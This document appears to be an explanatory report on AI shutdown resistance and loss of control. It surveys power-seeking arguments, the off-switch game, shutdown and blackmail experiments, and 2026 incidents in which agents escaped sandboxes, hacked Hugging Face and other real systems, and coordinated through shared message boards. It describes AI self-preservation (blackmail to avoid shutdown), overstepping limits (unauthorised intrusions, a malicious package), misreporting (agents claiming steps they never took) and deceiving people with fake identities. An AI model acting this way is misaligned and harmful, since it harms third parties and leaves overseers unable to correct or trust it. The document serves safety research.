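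He also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The count would matter if training picked goals more or less at random, but developers choose rewards, test the results and discard systems that misbehave. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we cannot learn what designers are likely to produce from a theorem that assumes almost nothing about them. He notes that most people want money but few rob banks. Similarly, even a proof that agents tend to seek power would leave open how much power they seek.

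In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds little convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she is likely to choose. He finds that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires, and choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency to survive, acquire resources or improve herself. For example, if her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her.

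Gallow finds a bias towards having more choices later, which is roughly what Turner and colleagues proved in their theorem, but he denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or power. A bias towards more choices is hardest to separate from a bias towards survival or power in the case of shutdown, because an agent that is off has no choices left. Gallow said in an online discussion that the natural objection is to how he distributes probability over possible desires. Thorstad makes much the same objection to the theorem.

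All these arguments assume the machine is a consistent maximiser, an agent that ranks every outcome and always picks the action with the best expected result. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip. Bostrom replies that an agent has little reason to remove inconsistencies that nobody will exploit. Today's language models can give different answers when the same question is reworded, so a proof about perfect maximisers is weak evidence of how often these models will resist. But even an inconsistent model can resist in a particular case if it gives the unfinished task more weight than the instruction to stop.

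The objections therefore weaken the theorem more than the argument it was meant to support. Counting reward functions cannot show how likely resistance is, because training does not pick goals at random. Russell's remark about the coffee still applies to any agent with an unfinished task. Whether the agent resists depends on what else it learned to give weight to in training, especially instructions to stop.

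### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. They modeled the problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain what would do so. It is considering a particular action and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

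Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields on average

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the robot waits for a person who never errs, the person allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting for the person to decide is worth 8 to the robot, and acting without waiting is worth 4, so the robot has a reason of its own to keep the off switch working. The difference comes entirely from what the person knows. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be the robot's best option.

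Real people make mistakes. Suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.8 × (1 − q) × 10 + 0.2 × q × (−20) = 8 − 12q.

This exceeds 4 only when q is below one third. If the person is less reliable than that, the robot estimates that it does better by disabling the switch and acting.

The limit shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the two payoffs stay the same and only the probability that the action is good changes.

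| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person to approve it. A person who never errs would only confirm the decision, and a person who sometimes errs would sometimes prevent a good action. This holds even if the certainty is unjustified. A robot that has the wrong goal, and assigns no probability to that possibility, will treat every attempt to stop it as a human error.

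Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines appropriately uncertain about their objectives, since unlimited deference would be dangerous too. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also consider a more realistic model of human error, in which people seldom choose wrongly when the stakes are high. Under that model, a machine has more reason to wait for a human decision than it would if people erred at a constant rate.

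The weakness of this solution is that it assumes the robot's only aim is the person's benefit, and the previous section showed how hard it is to give a machine that aim. Omohundro's chess robot could be very uncertain about the world and still have no reason to wait, because it isn't trying to satisfy its owner's wishes. Developers also don't write an explicit probability of being wrong into a language model. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is closer to current practice. It describes a longer interaction in which an AI system repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and the incentive to ask comes from rewards learned in training.

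Deference may also have a simpler source. Thorstad describes his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk and dropping it when asked. The dog prefers to eat it unless its owner tells it to let go. A model trained to follow instructions might likewise prefer to finish its task unless someone tells it to stop. Experiments can test whether models behave this way.

### Early experiments and the dispute over instructions

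In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the best-known test of whether AI models resist being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of mathematics problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message saying that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

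An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent in OpenAI's o3 and to zero in its GPT-5. Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that it should allow shutdown even if that interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a less worrying explanation, that the models had been told to finish the problems and the warning did not make clear that they should accept the interruption. When they explained to the models that complying meant continuing to request problems until the shutdown happened, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to erase them and replace them with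 a more capable system, which should have increased resistance if the models had a strong preference for survival.

These findings are strong evidence against a survival instinct but weaker evidence against the instrumental argument, which also says that a machine avoids shutdown only because it has work to finish. The results with clearer instructions show that the fourth premise can fail, because an explicit order to allow shutdown can outweigh the task. The difficulty in practice is that somebody has to think of giving the order and word it well.

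In one experiment from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer it tested showed at least some willingness to do harmful things such as blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use.

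*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises two further results from the earlier research. Rules against blackmail made it less frequent but did not prevent it. Even without a threat to the model, a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction was enough to make some models leak confidential documents.

Unclear instructions explain less here, since no reading of an office assistant's job includes blackmail. The artificial setting is a more serious problem. The emails gave the model a threat, a deadline and a secret to use against the one man who could cancel the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. So the model did not resort to blackmail simply because it thought it was being tested. The gap also suggests that a model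 which recognises a safety test may look safer than it is, which weakens the case for Pinker's confidence in testing. However, the comparison groups runs by what the model wrote, and whatever led it to call the situation real or a test may also have affected its behaviour.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues questioned the methods used to study AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach human language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory to test, and AI researchers risk doing the same. The blackmail experiment is open to each of these criticisms. A threatening email alone doesn't show how often a model would behave that way in ordinary work, or whether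 the model was protecting itself, pursuing its task or continuing a familiar kind of story.

### Larger tests in 2026

Two studies from late 2026 address part of this criticism by testing models in many situations and reporting how often they resist in each. Zhang and colleagues built 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an AI agent to make or carry out a decision about itself, such as shutting down, handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own error. They define self-preservation as any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and they make no claim about intent. The 15 models did this in 26.4 per cent of runs overall. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

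Their definition of self-preservation is broad enough to include arguing and stalling, but in 70 per cent of the runs where it occurred, the outcome that the person needed never happened. In 43 per cent, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it had not taken a step it had promised or claimed to have taken. Someone reading only the agents' messages would have missed those cases.

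The study also varied one pressure at a time. When the agent faced a restriction instead of deletion, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. We would expect this from the instrumental argument, since a restricted agent can still do some of its work. We would also expect it from a model that imitates human stories about death, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The distinction may not matter much to the person in charge because, as Zhang and colleagues note, an agent with tools can do real harm even if it is only playing a character with a survival instinct. Earlier studies, each with its own models and set-up, had produced conflicting results on whether a threat of deletion has any effect.

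*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took records of agents partway through ordinary programming work, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. In 63,000 trials with seven models, the agents failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model in one of these settings was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

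Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies. It showed self-preservation in 64 per cent of runs when a person let it make a decision about its own future, but it ignored a direct request to stop at most 1.1 per cent of the time. A single figure for how strongly a model resists shutdown would therefore mean little. The gap fits the view that models usually follow clear instructions, but it also shows that such instructions don't help when people leave the decision to the agent.

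In Biyani and colleagues' trials, agents gave mostly mundane reasons for not stopping. Some said the task came first, and others said the work was nearly finished. One model, after receiving a message that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." An agent that carries on because it has a bug to fix is much closer to Russell's coffee machine than to a machine afraid of dying. But stated reasons may not be the real causes, and about half of the non-compliant responses on software repairs gave no reason.

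Another common reason was doubt about whether the request was genuine. In separate trials without the signature check, Qwen's rate on command-line tasks was 47.5 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent with the check, and Claude Fable 5's was 23 per cent, compared with zero. This caution is partly justified, because an attacker can also tell an agent to stop. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

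The off-switch game has the same structure. To the agent, a message of unknown origin is like an instruction from a person with a high error rate, and ignoring it can be the better choice. A signature lowers that error rate. Signatures reduced non-compliance on command-line tasks in six of the seven models but did not eliminate it. In the sessions with real developers, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check confirmed that the request was authentic.

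## Why agents keep going past the limits set for them

An agent can get out of control without anyone trying to stop it. Suppose a company gives an agent a task and a set of limits, but the task is impossible within those limits because a file is missing or a password no longer works. The agent could report the problem and stop. If it keeps trying instead, it will run out of permitted approaches and may then try one that nobody permitted. That would be an out-of-scope action, meaning one that affects something the operator did not authorise the agent to touch. Control can be lost more simply this way than through resistance to shutdown, because the agent only has to keep trying when a limit blocks its task.

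### A model of repeated attempts

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, puts this sequence into mathematical form. The model treats an agent's run as a series of attempts, and each attempt has one of four results:

- The agent finishes the task within its limits, with probability s.
- The agent stops safely, by reporting that the task is infeasible or handing it to a person, with probability g.
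- The agent takes an out-of-scope action that has an effect, with probability e.
- The agent continues to the next attempt, with the remaining probability.

Statisticians call the first three "competing hazards" because whichever happens first ends the run, so the others can't happen. An attempt can be a single command or a whole round of work, as long as whoever measures it uses the same unit throughout.

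The probability of an out-of-scope action is itself a product,

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. If an agent tries on 5 per cent of its attempts and a fifth of those tries get through, e is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Training mostly changes a, while passwords, permissions and network barriers mostly change b. Halving either one halves e. However, the two can influence each other, since an agent that meets one barrier may look for a way round it.

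Some experiments have measured both how often agents attempt a prohibited action and how often they succeed. In a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke cites, agents running on one model attempted a prohibited action in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent. In another evaluation, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Counting only the successes in that evaluation would have revealed a problem in 12 per cent of runs, although the agents had tried in 92 per cent.

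Let h = s + g + e, the chance that an attempt ends the run in any way. For the run to end out of scope on a particular attempt, all the earlier attempts must have ended in "continue", each with probability 1 − h. Adding up the possibilities over at most K attempts gives

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by then, and e/h is the share of endings that are out of scope. Suppose that e and s are both 0.01 and the agent never stops voluntarily, so h is 0.02. Over ten attempts,

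F(10) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 0.0915.

A risk of 1 per cent per attempt has become a risk of about 9 per cent per run.

The table below applies the same formula, with e held at 0.01, to show how much depends on whether the agent can finish and whether it is willing to stop.

| Situation | s | g | Risk in 10 attempts | Risk in 100 attempts | Risk with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, agent never gives up | 0.20 | 0 | 4% | 5% | 5% |
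| Hard task, agent never gives up | 0.01 | 0 | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| Impossible task, agent never gives up | 0 | 0 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Impossible task, agent sometimes gives up | 0 | 0.09 | 7% | 10% | 10% |

Over ten attempts at an impossible task, an agent that never gives up is only slightly more dangerous than one that sometimes does, but over 100 attempts it is about six times as dangerous. If it never stops, it will eventually break its limits as long as its chance of doing so on each attempt stays above zero. Stopping safely therefore matters more as companies let agents work longer. This fits the coding experiment in which GPT-5 cheated far less once it could hand an impossible task to a person, although that option may also have changed how often the model tried to cheat.

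An operator can use the formula to set a maximum number of attempts. For the hard task in the table, keeping the risk below 5 per cent means allowing at most five attempts. But this assumes the probabilities stay the same throughout the run. An agent may be more likely to try something forbidden once the obvious approaches have failed, or once it learns that few attempts remain. Bouke therefore warns against reusing a limit for a different budget without checking how the agent's behaviour changes.

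### From one run to a thousand

The risk also builds up across runs. If each run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in an out-of-scope action, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such action in 1,000 runs is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

An agent's runs are often not independent. A company may run 1,000 copies of the same model on similar tasks in the same environment, so a gap in the network is open to all of them. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out. If the copies all get out together or not at all, the chance of at least one incident is also 1 in 1,000. If no two ever get out together, it is 100 per cent. The average number of incidents is one in both cases, but when copies fail together, a company could see a long clean record followed by many failures at once.

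Agents are even less independent when they can leave messages for one another, because one agent's discovery can help the rest. That discovery might be a way past a barrier, which raises e, or a legitimate solution, which raises s. Bouke treats the overall effect of sharing as a question to be tested by experiment.

### When an agent loses track of its limits

An agent might overstep its limits even when its task is possible, because it can lose the text that states them. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the program that runs the agent replaces older text with a summary. A summary of progress naturally covers what the agent has done and what remains, but it can easily omit what the agent must not do and still seem complete.

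In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such omissions in simulated workplaces. They gave agents ordinary jobs, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset, and always left a permitted way to finish. They then varied whether the job was urgent, whether the summary omitted the agent's limits, and whether a forbidden action was available. They counted a loss of control only if the agent carried out an unauthorised action, not if it merely considered one. Five models did six kinds of work over 1,200 runs.

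| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary not used, limits visible** | 0% | 9.33% |
| **Summary omitted the limits** | 0% | 55% |

The two rates are zero by design, since an agent can't carry out an action that the environment doesn't offer. When the action was available, agents took it in 9.33 per cent of runs with the limits in place and 55 per cent without them. The forbidden action always worked when it was available, so b was 1 in both cells and the difference comes from how often the agents tried. Urgency mattered less, raising the rate from 49 to 61 per cent when the limits were missing and the action was available.

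Ying and colleagues next chose ten new kinds of work and combined all three conditions. The agents overstepped in 62 per cent of 250 runs, with rates from 30 per cent for the model hy4-preview to 92 per cent for minimax-m2.7. When the researchers repeated the runs with the limits left in place, the rate fell to zero. Summarising was harmless in itself. On four of the ten kinds of work, agents never overstepped when the summary included the limits, compared with 87 per cent of runs when it did not. (The 87 per cent is higher than the overall 62 because these were the four kinds of work with the worst results.)

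In one job, the agent had to restore a failing online service. It was allowed to prepare a return to an earlier version of the software, but needed the release owner's approval to make the change. When the summary left out this requirement, the agent made the change without approval in all 25 runs.

The summary had removed the limits from the text these agents were working with, so they were not defying them. The experiment measured what agents do when they can take a powerful step and nobody has told them whether they may. These agents usually went ahead, where a careful employee would often have asked first. An easy but partial remedy is for a program to keep the limits in a separate place and add them to every summary. In the first part of the study, agents overstepped in 28 of 300 runs with the limits in full view, so the later drop to zero may not hold for every kind of work. The researchers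 also removed the limits on purpose, so the study does not show how often real summaries lose them.

### Intrusions during security tests

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while developers or outside evaluators were testing how well AI models could hack. In a common test called capture the flag, an agent has to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. Developers usually run these tests without the filters that block hacking in their public products, because they want to measure the model's full ability. The agent is told to attack, so it can overstep simply by attacking the wrong computer.

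After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also placed no limits on where the models could look for the flag they were asked to find.

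The three models behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching a fictional company's computers and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke in, taking passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four it recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
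- **An internal research model** could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Mythos 5's run shows that persistence can lead an agent far from its task. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found an email provider that did not require one. Early on, it had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

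Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

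The research model's decision to stop was weaker evidence of good judgement than it had seemed, because the model kept attacking in most of the restarted runs. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck. A single run cannot show how likely an agent is to stop.

Anthropic also found a possible reason in training for Mythos 5's persistence. The company had developed exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises. It trained a second version without them and also penalized that version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic has since called leaving them out a mistake. In later tests, adding a wider range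 of these exercises to training made the model less likely to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. There is thus a commercial reason to expect agents that stop too rarely, because customers notice at once when an agent gives up too easily but may never see that a persistent agent crossed a limit.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably exaggerate the danger, since the program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also correctly wrote that the situation was fake whenever they did serious harm.

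The September investigation uncovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the abort command failed because of a misconfiguration. According to Bouke, the agent tried to give up seven more times. It went on to break into the systems of outside organisations. In the model, g was zero because the software around the agent did not let the run end, even though the agent repeatedly attempted a safe stop. An observer who saw only the final result would have grouped this agent with one that never tried to stop.

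### An incident with the internet deliberately open

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

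In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

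AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything. It had not told them not to use that access to deceive people, because it assumed that a model's training made such an instruction unnecessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the intended limits. The competing-hazards model predicts trouble in this situation. But AISI points out that the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the information they needed.

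One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the exercise, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. Treating AISI's 10 runs as 10 independent failures would therefore give a misleading estimate of how often a fresh agent would fail in the same way.

### Other cases, including a disputed one

Some agents do stop. Bouke reports that Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times in May 2026, during tests by the security company Irregular, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Stopping limited the damage, but Gemini recognised the targets too late to prevent the intrusions.

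Agents can also exceed their limits on tasks they could have completed within them. In August 2026, researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had used an unintended internet connection to look up the answers to a test on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes this case and another in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached another company's systems during a security test. Bouke classifies Kimi K3's task as one it could have completed within its limits, so the model may have taken the forbidden route because it was easier.

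Nearly all these incidents took place in tests or training. The best-known exception is the company database mentioned earlier, which a coding agent from Replit deleted in July 2025. The agent had permission to alter the database, so the only protection was an instruction to leave the data alone. There was also no hacking exercise that could have confused the agent. This case is less dramatic than the intrusions, but it is closer to how most companies use agents.

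The facts of one reported incident are disputed. According to Bouke's audit, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal during an evaluation on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, and the incident became public on 24 September. A day later, the news site The Record reported growing doubts about claims that the agent had hacked the portal. Bouke counts the case as an out-of-scope action with a real effect. Leaving the case out is safer when judging what agents can do, and the general pattern holds without it.

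### What an audit of the incidents can show

Bouke also looked for common features in 22 incident reports, dated from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of them, the environment allowed an out-of-scope action to take effect, and the other two were experiments designed to keep any effects inside the sandbox. An open internet connection contributed to 19 of the incidents. According to 13 reports, the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help, while five do not mention stopping. Six of the 22 reports describe a task the agent could not complete within its limits.

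The figure of 20 out of 22 doesn't show that barriers almost always fail, because developers investigate and publish when something has gone wrong, and attempts that a barrier blocked rarely become incident reports. The reports don't include the number of blocked attempts, so nobody can calculate a or b from them. In the reported incidents where agents caused trouble, they usually got out through an ordinary gap, such as an open connection or an exposed password, that an operator could have closed.

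The number of impossible tasks is also uncertain because readers of the incident reports often disagreed about whether a task was possible. The auditor who extracted the data and a second reader, who did not see the auditor's answers, agreed in only 55 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.33. Most disagreements arose because one reader inferred an answer and the other recorded it as unknown. Whether the task was possible remains unknown for nine of the 22 incidents, so the true number of impossible tasks could be well above six. The readers agreed more often, in 77 per cent of cases, on whether the agent had stopped.

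Researchers can record every attempt in an experiment, so experiments could supply what the incident reports lack, but few do. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents and found that 87 recorded out-of-scope actions or violations of the task's rules, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate result, and only 20 did both. In 79, an agent that ran out of attempts received the same mark as one that failed. No evaluation released everything needed to estimate Bouke's full model. The criteria came from that model, so earlier work unsurprisingly fell short of them. Still, an evaluation that scores an honest "I can't do this" the same as a wrong answer cannot show whether an agent stops when it should, and a developer who trains on that score does not reward the agent for stopping rather than answering wrongly.

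Evaluations that measure whether agents stop when they should suggest that they are not good at it. Cheng and colleagues removed a tool that each task required and checked whether the agent noticed. Depending on the model, agents carried on anyway in 23.5 to 73.9 per cent of the 1,036 tasks.

### Counting incidents in ordinary use

In August 2026 the *Guardian* reported a sharp rise in cases of AI systems escaping their users' control, based on figures from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs the observatory with funding from AISI. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

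For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which users complained about an AI system's behaviour and attached a screenshot or a link to the conversation as evidence. They scored each report on the strength of its evidence, kept those with at least 5 points out of 9, and merged reports of the same event. From 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period.

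The researchers were looking for covert scheming, but they also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, as "loss of control". In some cases, coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. None of the 698 incidents was catastrophic, and on the scale introduced earlier they are deviations.

The count does show that this behaviour happens outside laboratories, to people who were not trying to provoke it. That answers part of the criticism that researchers have seen it only in contrived experiments. It also gives researchers examples they can try to reproduce.

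The 4.9-fold rise in incidents over six months does not establish that agents are becoming less reliable. If people used agents twice as much in July as in June, and the agents failed equally often, the number of incidents would double. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing interest in the subject by counting posts that discussed scheming in general. Those posts rose only 1.7-fold, so greater interest is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the number of posts does not measure how much work agents do, and agents may have taken on far more of it in those six months.

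Users' habits also affect the count. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 and that software developers had posted most of them. A case enters the data only if someone notices it, considers it important and describes it on X, so the total is probably far too low. The trend could be wrong in either direction. The Observatory warns that the spread of AI tools and people's willingness to post affect its figures (InternetUA, *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць*, 2026). The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late July may have made users more likely to notice and report odd behaviour.

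Other counts differ because they measure something else. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI of all kinds, added 148 incidents from May through July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). That is about half the number the Observatory recorded in July alone. Such databases rely heavily on news coverage, and news outlets seldom report incidents like a deleted folder.

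Calculating a failure rate requires the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Anthropic's first search found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. The difference reflects the choice of models, the difficulty of the task and the open internet connection, and neither figure applies to an agent doing routine work such as sorting invoices. The Observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). If the companies also published how many runs they had monitored, outsiders could tell whether a rise in incidents came from a higher failure rate or from greater use of agents.

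## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. No person had told them to attack it. The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and a longer technical report gives the details. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

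### Messages between isolated agents

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes without internet access. The company connected the sandboxes to a shared internal store of software packages so that the agents could still install software. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in which agents could not get the files they needed.

On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without the internet. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and at one point tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package store. On 12 May, another agent, which was missing a scientific data file, left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the store became an unofficial message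 board. The agents could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

By 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet through the store, and a month later they gained administrator rights over it. Their activity overloaded the store, which failed late on 4 July. The security team took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a new version running by 6 July. The rebuild erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

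OpenAI had been training an internal research model during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet, and erasing the board did not undo what that model had learned. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not plan to release it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, ran most or all of the rest.

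### Into Hugging Face

The hacking test was ExploitGym, a version of capture the flag in which each agent must get hidden text by using a specific flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and created new message boards. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

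The attack began with passwords and access keys that people had left exposed. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, including some of the company's credentials. That afternoon agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access in more than one cluster (a group of linked computers). According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private collections of source code.

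Most agents on the board joined the attack quickly. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90 per cent of these took part, though some may have done so only briefly. At the height of the attack, about 60 per cent of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The attack therefore ended partly by accident and partly because of Hugging Face's defences, and it is unclear how far it would otherwise have gone.

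### OpenAI's own cluster

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they regained administrator rights over the package store. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and tools that earlier agents had left there, and used them to get back in. Agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster.

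A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day about unusual activity involving the store's credentials. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of more of the cluster. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

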